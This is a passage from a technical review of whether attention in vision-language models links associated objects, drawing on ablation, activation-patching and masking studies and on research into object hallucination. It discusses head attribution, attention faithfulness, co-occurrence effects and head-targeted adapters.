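Here *xₙ* is 1 if head *n* is intact and 0 if it is ablated, *b* is a constant, and the attribution coefficient θ*ₙ* estimates how much the head contributes. In the example with heads A and B, each head is intact in 25% of the runs. When A is intact the logit is 1, and when A is ablated the logit averages 0.25, because B is sometimes intact. A's coefficient is the difference, 0.75, and B's is the same. The regression detects both heads, but it predicts a logit of 1.56 when both are intact, while the true value is 1. Attribution coefficients describe what a head adds when most other heads are ablated, which can differ from what it adds to an intact model.

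The regression explained between 77% and 92% of the variance in runs it had not been fitted to, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues then started with every head ablated and restored heads in order of their coefficients. They needed fewer heads to recover 80% of the logit than when they chose heads at random, by attention weight, or by the effect of removing each head alone. They had to ablate many more heads to bring the logit below 20% than they had to restore to recover 80%, which is further evidence of redundancy.

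#### Attention weights and attribution coefficients

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's attribution coefficient and the amount of attention it gave to the image, in any of the ten models. They show this in scatter plots but don't report a correlation coefficient. In the LLaVA models, for example, many heads in early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little.

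How they averaged the weights may partly explain this. The attention measure averages over all of the roughly 20 text positions, including the words of the question. But in another experiment, they found that the image information needed for the answer goes to only a few positions at the end of the prompt, the marker for the assistant's turn and the final colon. When they let only those positions receive image information in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 97.7% of the logit remained. A head that attends to the image mainly from the question's words would have a high average weight but little effect. Measuring attention only from those final positions might have revealed a stronger relationship.

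The relationship is stronger across image positions. Kim and colleagues ablated random sets of patches and fitted the same kind of regression, with one coefficient per patch. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these coefficients correlated with attention at 0.70. The attention map gave more weight to the heads and text positions that the earlier tests had identified as important. Attention can therefore be a fairly good guide to which patches matter once ablation has identified the relevant heads, but it doesn't identify those heads itself.

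Even then, many patches with high attention had little effect. Only some patches on the main object mattered, along with a few in the background. This is a problem for studies that measure a link between two objects by adding up the attention between their outlines, because some of the information about an object may be stored outside its outline.

#### Similar objects use similar heads

Another finding from the same study seems to support the association claim. Kim and colleagues took each photograph's list of attribution coefficients, one per head, and plotted the lists on a two-dimensional map that places similar lists close together. Photographs of the same object formed clusters, even when the object's size and position differed. Objects from the same broad category, such as animals, were usually close together too. Further tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B gave consistent results for photographs,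 sketches and clip art, and rewording the question hardly changed the coefficients.

This is a kind of semantic organisation, but not attention between related objects. The model may use the same heads to send information from image to text for a picture of a dog and a separate picture of a horse. The two animals never appear together, so there can be no attention between them. Kim and colleagues chose photographs with one main object, which leaves little opportunity to study links between objects.

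The organisation is also taxonomic, whereas the association claim is often about thematic pairs such as dogs and leashes. The clusters may also partly reflect the words in the answers. If "dog" and "horse" have similar vectors in the model's output vocabulary, a head that raises the logit of one will tend to raise the logit of the other. A model could therefore show these clusters even if its image positions attended to one another without regard to meaning.

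### Editing objects, attributes and relations

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) addresses relations more directly. The researchers changed one meaningful feature of a photograph at a time and looked for the parts of the model involved in answering questions about that feature. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B on 12,647 yes-or-no questions: 2,800 about attributes such as colour, 4,902 about objects, and 4,945 about spatial relations and actions.

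To change a red car into a green one, Wang and colleagues first had a language model replace "red" with "green" in the question. A segmentation program outlined the car, and an image editor repainted only that region. The researchers inspected the results by hand and rejected about 10% of the edits. They kept cases in which the vision-language model answered correctly about the original picture and wrongly about the edited one.

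They then used activation patching, also called causal tracing. They ran the model on the edited picture, replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the original picture, and measured how far the logit of the original answer recovered. If vectors from one layer restore the answer, that layer carries information the answer depends on. Information about objects connected with the text in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations did so later, in roughly layers 9 to 15.

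To find positive and negative heads, they replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. A head is "positive" if replacing it most reduces the probability of the right answer on questions the model had answered correctly, and "negative" if replacing it most increases that probability on questions the model had got wrong.

Different positive heads recur for questions about objects, attributes and relations. In LLaVA, for instance, head 8 of layer 13 and head 15 of layer 14 recur for relations but not for objects or attributes. The negative heads overlap much more, with the same three appearing for all three kinds of question. Head 11 of layer 0 is positive for objects and negative for relations, so a head can help with one task and interfere with another.

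Removing the ten strongest positive heads reduced accuracy, while removing ten random heads made little difference:

| Model and questions | All heads | Without ten positive heads | Without ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, attributes | 77.49% | 75.01% | 77.46% |
| LLaVA, objects | 93.37% | 92.27% | 93.24% |
| LLaVA, relations | 83.29% | 79.75% | 83.00% |
| InstructBLIP, attributes | 79.46% | 77.85% | 79.34% |
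| InstructBLIP, objects | 93.12% | 91.08% | 93.04% |
| InstructBLIP, relations | 88.55% | 77.84% | 89.50% |

The drop is largest for relations in both models, though in LLaVA it is only 3.5 points. The main results come from the same questions that were used to choose the heads, which tends to make the effect of removing them look larger.

These heads matter for questions about relations, but they may not link the related objects. Replacing a head's entire output also removes the information it moves from image to text and between words. The two LLaVA heads would be good candidates for a test that blocks only the attention between objects.

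### Removing what the model attends to

Changing the image also gives evidence about whether an attention map is faithful. If the map identifies the region an answer depends on, deleting that region should change the answer more often than deleting a random region of the same size.

*AnswerMap* (2026) reports this test on Qwen3-VL-4B, using questions that the model had answered correctly. The paper divides each picture into an 8 by 8 grid and turns eight of the 64 squares grey. It compares attention with its own method, which shows the model horizontal and vertical strips of the picture and asks whether each contains what the question is about. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

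| Squares deleted | Questions about text in the picture | Questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Highest in AnswerMap's own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did better than chance at identifying the regions that mattered for text in pictures, but it missed many of them. It did no better than random deletion for objects and relations. However, the comparison combines the attention of a whole layer, so it could miss a few heads with faithful maps. Attention sinks could also draw the layer's map away from the relevant object.

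*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a very different result from masking the regions to which one component of its model, the visual grounder, attended most. Accuracy on V*, a visual search benchmark, fell from 83.8% to 36.5%, whereas random masking lowered it only to 77.7%. Attention is evidently more faithful in some components and tasks than in others. *AnswerMap* also cites *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song et al., 2026) as evidence that faithfulness varies between inputs and that often no single attended region is necessary. Redundancy in the image would explain the second finding. If both the leash and the owner's raised hand suggest that the dog is on a leash, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged.

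#### Focused attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found no detectable correlation between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct, although concentrated attention is commonly assumed to make a correct answer more likely. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, measuring the entropy of the attention over the image and the number of separate clumps it formed on 3,090 examples. The correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

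The model's internal vectors were a much better guide than its attention to whether an answer was correct. On questions about whether an object was present, a classifier that read a single layer's vector distinguished LLaVA's correct answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.956, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers scored 0.725.

In one of their examples, which involves a thematic pair, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. It concentrated its attention on a single region and answered "no", although the correct answer was "yes". *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally, in which models often attend to the right evidence but still answer wrongly.

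Attention could still be faithful despite its near-zero correlation with correctness, because a model might depend heavily on the region it attends to and misinterpret it. Mann and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by masking parts of the image. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Hiding a random 30% would also reduce accuracy somewhat, so only part of each drop can be evidence that the most-attended patches mattered more than others.

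#### Important patches outside the object

Causal tracing can also locate the image vectors on which an output depends. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look*, began with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They added noise to the picture, then restored the original vector at one patch in one layer, and calculated how much of the lost score came back:

$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

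If noise reduces the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring a patch raises it to 0.25, Γ is 0.5. Across 100 examples, Γ correlated at only 0.062 with the patch's overlap with the object the phrase described. In six larger VLMs, with two ways of degrading the picture, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

Kumar S and colleagues conclude that the most influential patches often lie outside the target. But they measured overlap with intersection over union, which is low for a small patch even when it is entirely inside a large target. One patch they present as a mismatch, with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could well be such a case. Some important patches had no overlap at all, so the conclusion may still be right, but the correlations probably make the mismatch look larger than it is. The study also didn't measure how much attention the important vectors receive, only where they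 are.

### Blocking the link between two objects

To show that a link between related objects affects an answer, an experiment has to change that link and leave the rest of the model alone. The standard technique is attention knockout, which sets a chosen attention weight to 0, as a causal mask does. None of the studies described so far compares blocking links between related objects with blocking equally strong links between unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues block attention from text to image, and Wang and colleagues replace whole heads.

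An experiment could use photographs in which a dog is on a leash and next to a bench. The researchers would choose heads that link the dog to both with about the same weight, and check that the contributions are about the same length. They should also match the leash and the bench for position, size and appearance, as in the comparisons of attention weights.

One more control is easy to overlook. If the question is whether the dog is on a leash, blocking the link to the leash may do more damage simply because the question is about the leash. The researchers should therefore ask about each pair and block each link in turn. Suppose they measure the margin by which the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no":

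| Question | Nothing blocked | Dog–leash link blocked | Dog–bench link blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dog on a leash? | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Is the dog next to a bench? | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

In these invented results, blocking either link causes a drop of 0.3 when the question is about the other object, which measures the general damage. Blocking the dog–leash link causes a drop of 0.9 when the question is about the leash, and blocking the dog–bench link causes a drop of 0.6 when it is about the bench. After subtracting the general damage, the effects are 0.6 and 0.3. The association claim predicts this larger effect for the leash. If both effects were 0.3, the model would be using links to relate whichever objects the question named, whether or not they normally go together. The comparison would have to be repeated over many pairs, since leashes and benches differ in other ways.

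The questions must also require looking at the picture. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing a substantial fraction of the image positions barely reduced scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark. On such questions, blocking a few links would have little effect even if the model normally used them. This is especially likely when the question is whether a dog is on a leash, because a model may guess "yes" from knowing that dogs often are. If the leash lay unattached on the ground in half the pictures, that guess would be wrong half the time.

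#### What blocking changes

Blocking a link removes information and also raises the remaining weights, which must still sum to 1. In the earlier example of the cow's tail, blocking the link to the cow would raise the tail's weight to itself from 0.11 to 0.73 and its weight to the tree from 0.04 to 0.27. The answer might change because the tail has lost information from the cow, or because it now receives more than six times as much from the tree.

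Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, account for this when they estimate the effect of blocking without running the model again. *R* is the set of positions to be blocked, *Aⱼ* is the attention that position *j* receives, and *Gⱼ* is the gradient, an estimate of how fast the word's logit would rise if *Aⱼ* increased:

$$\Delta(R)\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\left(G_j-\bar{G}\right)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j},\qquad \bar{G}=\sum_k A_kG_k$$

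Subtracting the average gradient, *Ḡ*, accounts for the attention that moves to other positions when one is blocked. If every position is equally useful, all the gradients are equal and the estimated effect is 0, however large the blocked weight. Wahba and colleagues use the estimate to choose heads that matter for a particular word. In six VLMs, blocking those heads' attention to the image affected the word more than doing the same to heads chosen by five other criteria.

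Their formula estimates how attention from the position that writes the word affects a score read out at the same layer. For a link between two image positions, the gradient would have to be traced back from the final answer through all the later layers. Such an estimate could narrow down the thousand or more heads of a typical VLM before anyone runs the full experiment, but it may be poor for strong links because it assumes that the logit changes in proportion to the weights. Replacing the blocked information with an average from other photographs, as Kim and colleagues do, is a useful check because it keeps the model's vectors closer to normal.

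#### Redundant links and indirect routes

Blocking the dog–leash link in one head will often have no effect because other heads provide the same connection. The researchers could instead block it in every head and layer at once, or block it in random subsets and then fit a regression, as Kim and colleagues did. In a LLaVA-type model, they would also have to block it in the vision encoder, which may already have combined information about the dog and the leash before the patches enter the language model.

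Information can also reach the answer without the direct link between the dog and the leash. It may move from the dog's patches to a background patch that the leash's patches attend to later, or it may reach the answer position separately from each object. A null result from blocking the direct link would therefore show only that the model can answer without it, and the model may still use the link when it is available. A reverse experiment would block all attention between different objects, then restore only the links between related ones. If this recovers much more of the answer than restoring equally strong links between unrelated objects, the links between related objects carry useful information, even if the intact model has other routes.

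### Open and closed models

All the tests of attention described here used models with public weights. The large VLMs among them are mostly versions of LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, but also include PaliGemma, InstructBLIP, DeepSeek-VL and a few others. Most have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, although *AnswerMap* repeated its main deletion test on a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion. Results from one family may not carry over to another, especially where the models differ in how image positions can attend to each other.

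Only the companies that run closed models can do these experiments on them, because they don't give outsiders attention weights or a way to block a link. Outsiders can still change the picture and observe the answer. The method in *AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also ran on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, where one 8 by 8 map took 16 requests. Such a map can indicate that an answer about a dog depends on the region containing the leash, but not whether the model passes information from the leash to the dog or processes them separately and combines them at the end.

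## Whether association explains what models say about a scene

A VLM that correctly names a laptop in an office may be using the laptop's own pixels, the desk around it, or both. If it mentions a fork when the table holds only a plate, the plate may be the reason. In both cases, an association between objects seems to affect what the model writes, and researchers have measured attention in both to find out how. Showing that the association affects the answer is easier than showing that attention between objects is responsible, because the association could affect the answer without such attention.

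### Naming an object that doesn't fit

In *COOCO*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of places such as offices and kitchens, without people or animals. Each photograph had one object marked as the target. They erased it and used an image generator to paint in another object of similar real-world size, varying how well the new object suited the scene. For example, an office desk might hold a piece of ham instead of a laptop.

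The score for how well an object fits is the cosine between word vectors for the object and the scene, such as "ham" and "office". It therefore relates the object to a kind of place, not to the other objects in the picture. The data include 5,480 pictures with low relatedness, 5,572 with medium and 1,771 with high, plus 1,862 originals. In another 1,848 pictures, the generator painted in an object of the same kind as the original, which helps separate the effects of editing from those of a poor fit.

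Merlo and colleagues tested KOSMOS-2, Molmo, xGen-MM, Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, which range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had to name the object at given coordinates in a picture. The researchers also added moderate or heavy noise to that object, its surroundings or the whole picture.

Without noise, the models named about 80% of the original objects and their same-kind replacements, about 50% of the highly related replacements, and about 40% of the other replacements. The drop from 80% to 50% can't be due to fit alone, since both groups fit their scenes. The replacements come from a much wider range of objects than the original targets, and many may be harder to name or paint. The smaller drop from 50% to 40% is better evidence that fit matters.

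The noise conditions are more informative because they change the scene while leaving the target equally hard to see. Merlo (2024), in *Cognitive and Human-Inspired Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Scene Understanding*, reports average accuracy for an earlier version of the data. These are the results with heavy noise on the target:

| Object | Rest of the picture clear | Rest of the picture noisy too |
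|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| Medium relatedness | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Low relatedness | 0.4% | 2.4% |

A clear scene makes the models better at naming a hidden object that belongs there and worse at naming one that doesn't, as expected if they guess "laptop" because the room is an office. The measurement doesn't use attention, so this evidence about the models' outputs doesn't depend on how attention weights are interpreted.

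A clear scene lowers accuracy more consistently than it raises it. In the later data, the smaller LLaVA-OneVision named 22.8% of the heavily obscured original objects when the scene was clear and 20.0% when it was noisy. It named 22.2% of the same-kind replacements when the scene was clear and 25.3% when it was noisy. For poorly fitting objects, a clear scene lowered accuracy from 3.0% to 0.7%.

The model could name a fifth of the original targets even with heavy noise over the entire picture, perhaps because the noise leaves some of the shape visible. The original targets also come from only 18 categories, so guessing a common household object will often succeed.

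When the target is easy to see, the scene has little effect on this model's accuracy. Heavy noise on the surroundings changed its accuracy on objects that fit the scene poorly from 37.6% to 37.7%.

Merlo and colleagues also found that when noise covered the target, the model's correct answers were closer in meaning to the scene label than its correct answers without noise. They interpret this as the model compensating by relying more on the scene when it has less information about the object. But a selection effect would produce the same result. When the target is barely visible, the model's correct answers will mostly be for objects that are easy to guess from the scene, even if it treats every picture the same way.

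### Attention to the object and its surroundings

For the smaller LLaVA-OneVision, Merlo and colleagues compared the attention on the target with the attention on the rest of the picture. Their measure combines two kinds of attention:

$$r_l=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{target}}M_l(p)}{\sum_{p\in\text{context}}M_l(p)},\qquad M_l(p)=\sum_j a_j\,V_{j,l}(p)$$

Here *aⱼ* is the attention from the answer to image position *j*, averaged over all heads and layers of the language model. *Vⱼ,ₗ* is a map of the attention between position *j* and the other patches in layer *l* of the vision encoder. Before these maps were used, the average map over the whole dataset was subtracted from them and negative values were set to zero, which should remove patches that attract attention in every picture.

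Suppose the answer gives a weight of 0.7 to a laptop patch and 0.3 to a desk patch. In some layer, the laptop patch's map has 0.3 on the target and 0.7 on the context, and the desk patch's map has 0.1 and 0.9. The ratio is then (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.32.

The ratio peaks between layers 7 and 15 of the vision encoder. The appendix and Merlo's thesis show that *l* counts the encoder's layers, although the article's discussion describes the peak as attention in the decoder, meaning the language model, and compares it with other studies of language-model layers. The language model's weights are averaged before they enter the formula, so they are the same at every point on the curve, and the peak can't show when the language model attends to the object. The encoder also finishes running before the language model processes the question, so its maps can't depend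 on which object the question is about.

Objects that fit poorly get more attention, even when the model names them wrongly. The thesis gives these averages over all layers, without noise:

| Object | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| Medium relatedness | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| Low relatedness | 0.096 | 0.089 |

The largest difference here is between untouched and edited pictures, so the encoder may be responding to traces of the editing. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because in the later study, replacements of the same kind as the original object got slightly more attention than the originals but less than objects of a different kind. Merlo and colleagues found a similar effect in VISIONS, a set of photographs in which the odd objects were really there.

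They suggest that the model may detect that an object is out of place even when it fails to name it. A simpler possibility is that ham could attract attention because its colour and texture differ from everything else on a desk, without the encoder representing that ham doesn't belong in offices. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing objects that fit the scene with objects that don't, where both stand out equally from their surroundings.

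Models also pay more attention to the target when they answer correctly, but image quality could contribute to both the attention and the correct answers. A well-painted object is easier to recognise and may also attract more attention. In the thesis, removing the poorly generated pictures raised both accuracy and the attention ratio.

#### Comparison with human gaze

Merlo and colleagues compare their results with an eye-tracking study by Damiano and colleagues (2024), in which people looked more at highly expected and highly unexpected objects than at those that fitted the scene moderately well, giving a U-shaped curve. In the model, too, a curve described the attention ratio better than a straight line did. Its lowest point was 0.66 of the way along the scale of fit in VISIONS and 0.76 in COOCO.

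But most of this curve is a decline. From the reported coefficients, the rise after the lowest point is about a quarter as large as the fall before it in VISIONS and about a tenth as large in COOCO. A quadratic curve would also fit better than a straight line if attention fell and then levelled off. So the model's results resemble the human ones mainly in that unexpected objects attract more attention.

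None of this shows whether attention links related objects. The ratio combines all attention outside the target into one total, so a low value for a laptop in an office could mean that attention strongly links the laptop to the desk, or that it is spread over the walls and carpet.

### Mentioning a fork because of a plate

Object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that isn't in the picture, is another test. Suppose a VLM describes a table with a plate on it and mentions a fork that isn't there. One hypothesis is that the model mentions the fork because it attends to the plate.

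Attention between the two objects can't explain this, because there is no fork in the image. The relevant attention weight must be from the position where the model writes "fork" to the plate's patches. Attention between objects that are present could still contribute indirectly. For example, attention between the plate and a glass might add information about a place setting to their vectors, making "fork" more likely.

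The hypothesis makes three predictions:

- **Co-occurrence:** The model should hallucinate objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, more often than their overall frequency would explain.
- **Attention:** When the model writes "fork", it should attend to the plate, and more than it does when it hallucinates something unrelated to plates.
- **Intervention:** Hiding the plate, or blocking attention to it, should make "fork" less likely. Doing the same to an unrelated object with equal attention should have a smaller effect.

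Other explanations predict some of the same results. The model might mistake a knife for a fork, in which case its attention would go to the knife. Or it might already have written "plate", and the word alone could make "fork" more likely, as it would in a text-only model.

### Which objects models hallucinate

The prediction about co-occurrence has the most support. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) used photographs that contain dining tables and counted how often four VLMs hallucinated the ten objects that most often accompany a table in MSCOCO. The more often an object accompanied tables, the more often the models hallucinated it. But the paper found a similar pattern for objects that are common overall, and chairs and cups are common with or without a table. PMI would be a better measure than a raw count because it adjusts for how common each object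 is.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), captions with hallucinations tended to have higher co-occurrence scores than captions without them. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) looked at individual objects. In two sets of results, 20% and 16% of the hallucinated objects were the ones that appeared most often in the training data with something the caption had already mentioned.

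Some of these matches would occur by chance. If a caption has already named five of MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object, and each has a different top companion that the caption hasn't named, an object chosen at random from the other 75 would be one of those companions 7% of the time. The observed percentages are two to three times that, although frequent objects would match more often than randomly chosen ones. Still, at least 80% of the hallucinated objects were not the top companion of any object mentioned before them.

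Changing the picture gives stronger evidence than counting. *SpurLens* (2025) removed the patches showing a target object before they reached the vision encoder, then asked models whether the object was there. The models answered yes more often when the rest of the picture contained things that usually go with the target. Some models also reported objects in a black image, so part of the hallucination rate doesn't depend on anything visible. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) edits pictures to break up common pairs of objects and measure how much models depend on those pairs.

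Part-whole relations can have a similar effect. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from real photographs, and models often reported that the part was visible. *ReactBench* (2026) deleted objects and sorted the errors by whether the deleted object was attached to something visible, had a role in what someone was doing, or merely belonged in the scene. These categories roughly match part-whole relations, thematic relations and shared backgrounds.

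However, ReactBench used a language model to sort the errors, and the model's instructions stated that co-occurrence had caused them. The categories can suggest which kinds of association are common among the errors, but they are not independent evidence that association caused them.

### The attention gap between real and hallucinated objects

Many studies have assumed that models hallucinate when they attend too little to the image, and a simple comparison appears to support this. *IKOD* (2025) found that, across eight models, attention to the image was 0.1% to 9.7% lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones. The hallucinated objects also came later in the captions, by 4.8% to 21.8% of the caption's length.

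This second difference could produce the first, because image attention falls as a caption gets longer. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 MSCOCO images. It measured attention to the 20 image patches that received the most, averaged over all heads in layers 5 to 18, and compared real and hallucinated objects at the same position in the caption. At most positions, hallucinated objects got at least as much attention as real ones.

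They plot these results without giving the values, so the following table uses invented numbers to show how the reversal works:

| Position in caption | Real mentions | Average attention | Hallucinated mentions | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Late | 200 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.12 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.18 | 100 | 0.14 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention in both the early and late rows but less overall, because most of them come late, when attention is low for every word. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If *A* is attention, *t* is the position and *y* indicates whether the object is real, the overall average is

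$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid y]=\sum_t p(t\mid y)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid y,t]$$

Real and hallucinated objects differ in *p*(*t* | *y*), the proportion of their mentions at each position, so one group can have a higher average overall even if its average is lower at every position.

Repetition also matters, because models attend to the image more when they first mention an object than when they repeat it, and they repeat real objects more often. So at any given position, more of the mentions of real objects are repeats, which lowers their average attention to the image. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

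Attention from individual heads can still help identify hallucinations. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to detect them from each head's attention, the model's confidence, and the word's position and repetition. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 93.5 with the attention data and 82.8 without it. Averaging over heads and layers therefore hides differences in particular heads. In the last ten layers, for instance, hallucinated objects sometimes received more attention than real ones.

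But this doesn't test the fork hypothesis. For each head, the classifier received the average weight of the 20 most-attended patches and a measure of how evenly the weight was spread among them. It had no information about where those patches were or what they showed, so it couldn't distinguish a head that attends to the plate from one that attends equally strongly to the wall.

### What hallucinated words attend to

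Where attention goes matters more for the hypothesis than how much there is. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, studied both in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images. Attention from object words to the image was strongest in layers 20 to 27, where real and hallucinated objects received about the same amount. These amounts are averages over all positions in a caption, so by themselves they are open to the problem that Zohrabi and colleagues found. If attention also falls with position in these layers, hallucinated objects would get more than real ones at the same position.

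Wang and colleagues then used a method called the logit lens to convert the vectors of the attended patches into words. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the patches it attended to produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that didn't produce the word.

#### The masking test

To find out whether these patches caused the error, Wang and colleagues covered them in the original picture and had the model describe it again. They distinguish two outcomes:

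1. The hallucinated object disappears from the new description. They call this visual uncertainty and attribute it to unclear or confusing regions, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model describes as a bowl.
2. The object remains, and attention moves to other patches. They call this a contextual prior, as when a model adds a microwave to a kitchen. They suggest that the model has to attend somewhere before it writes an object's name, while the context determines which name it writes.

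Errors from visual uncertainty were about twice as common as errors from contextual priors. *VOPE* (2025) describes an error from visual uncertainty in which LLaVA-1.5 attended strongly to another object and called it a bowl. Low attention to the image was more typical of objects the model had been asked to imagine.

The masking test doesn't show that association causes a third of hallucinations. Suppose the model writes "fork" because it attends to the plate. Covering the plate would then remove "fork" from the output, and the test would count the case as visual uncertainty, even though the plate was clear. The test attributes a hallucination to context when the most-attended patches were *not* necessary for it, so these cases are poor candidates for an effect of attention to a particular object.

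The logit lens could help distinguish association from mistaken recognition. If the attended patches decode to "plate" and covering them removes "fork" from the output, the plate may well have prompted it. If they decode to nothing clear or to something that resembles a fork, a mistake in recognition is more likely. Wang and colleagues report that the patches in contextual cases often decode to objects that are in the image, but they don't report how often this happens when masking removes the hallucination.

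The 2:1 ratio may also be too high. Covering any part of a picture can change the description, and the new description may leave out the fork for reasons unrelated to the covered patches. The study doesn't compare these masks with masks of the same size elsewhere in the picture. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), which tests 180 correctly mentioned objects, handles this better by keeping the caption fixed and comparing covering the object with covering an area of equal size.

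In one head, covering the object reduced attention to the image from 0.264 to 0.206, so more than three-quarters of it remained. This is another reason not to treat the amount of attention to the image as a sign that the model has found the object it names.

### Changing 32 heads

If certain heads caused hallucinations, changing those heads should make hallucinations less frequent. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, tried this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 200 images to rank the model's 1,024 heads by how much less they attended to the image around hallucinated words than around real ones. They then ablated heads one at a time, including some low-ranked ones, and measured the change in the probability of the hallucinated word. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, which are spread over 19 layers.

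Next they trained a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that changes the queries, keys and values of only these heads. The training favoured human captions over the model's own captions that contained hallucinations. They also added a rule that operates while the model writes. If *g* is the share of the 32 heads' attention that goes to the image, and *g* falls below 0.08, the rule changes the logit of every object word by

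$$10\,(g-0.08)$$

At *g* = 0.03, for example, each object word loses 0.5, which cuts its odds against other words by about 40%.

The table shows the results on 400 other images:

| Version | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of object mentions | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.370 | 0.156 | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 0.265 | 0.104 | 27.6 |
| Rule only | 0.310 | 0.141 | 62.1 |
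| Both | 0.230 | 0.096 | 29.6 |

With both changes, the model's recall, the proportion of objects in the picture that it mentioned, fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The captions were also less than half as long, which explains part of the improvement, as Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge. The human captions they used for training are short, which taught the model to be brief as well as accurate.

#### The controls

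To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained the same adapter on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 images, 40% of the captions from this version contained a hallucinated object, about the same as for the original model. With the selected heads, 10% did.

This is good evidence that the selected heads influence the captions more than the random ones do, although a single random set doesn't show how much the results would vary between sets. It isn't clear which aspect of the captions the selected heads influence. The random heads may have been worse at learning to write short captions, and the article doesn't report how long their captions were.

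Another control gave every version the same maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words). With a limit of 64, the proportion of captions with a hallucination was 0.280 for the original model and 0.215 for the changed one. With a limit of 128, it was 0.512 and 0.215. So the changed model still did better when the original couldn't write its usual long captions. But even with the lower limit, the changed model's captions were shorter, averaging 27.9 words compared with the original's 49.5, and the hallucinated share of object mentions fell only from 0.107 to 0.091. Sandhu and colleagues note that captions of equal length still haven't been compared.

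#### Why success doesn't reveal the mechanism

Even a large improvement at equal length wouldn't show that these heads encode associations such as the one between plates and forks. Sandhu and colleagues chose the heads for their overall attention to the image and their effect on hallucinated words, not for what they attend to within the image. A head that makes the model more likely to name any object could meet both criteria. The ranking also didn't control for word position, so it may have favoured heads whose image attention falls late in a caption, though the ablation step should have removed some of these.

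Training can also give a head a function it didn't have before. If an adapter makes a head suppress doubtful nouns and the model then makes fewer errors, the head is a useful place to intervene, but it may not have caused the original errors.

A more specific check would sort the hallucinated objects by how strongly each is associated with the things in the picture. If changing the heads removed hallucinations of associated objects, such as forks, but didn't reduce recognition mistakes, association would be a better explanation. If both kinds of mistake fell equally, the heads would more likely affect how readily the model mentions objects in general.

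Other changes to attention can also reduce hallucinations. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, studied models' tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they took attention away from the tokens that come before the image, such as the system message. Giving this attention to the question's text worked better than giving it to the image on five of six benchmarks. They criticise earlier work for assuming that if boosting image attention reduces hallucinations, too little image attention must have caused them.

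Zohrabi and colleagues reduced hallucinations without changing the model. They used their classifier to mark suspicious objects in finished captions, then had GPT-5 delete those objects. The proportion of LLaVA captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6%.

### From association to output

Associations affect what VLMs say. A clear view of an office makes models worse at naming a barely visible object that doesn't belong there. Models are also more likely to report an object whose patches have been removed if the picture still contains things that usually accompany it. These results come from changing the picture, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between hallucinations and training counts.

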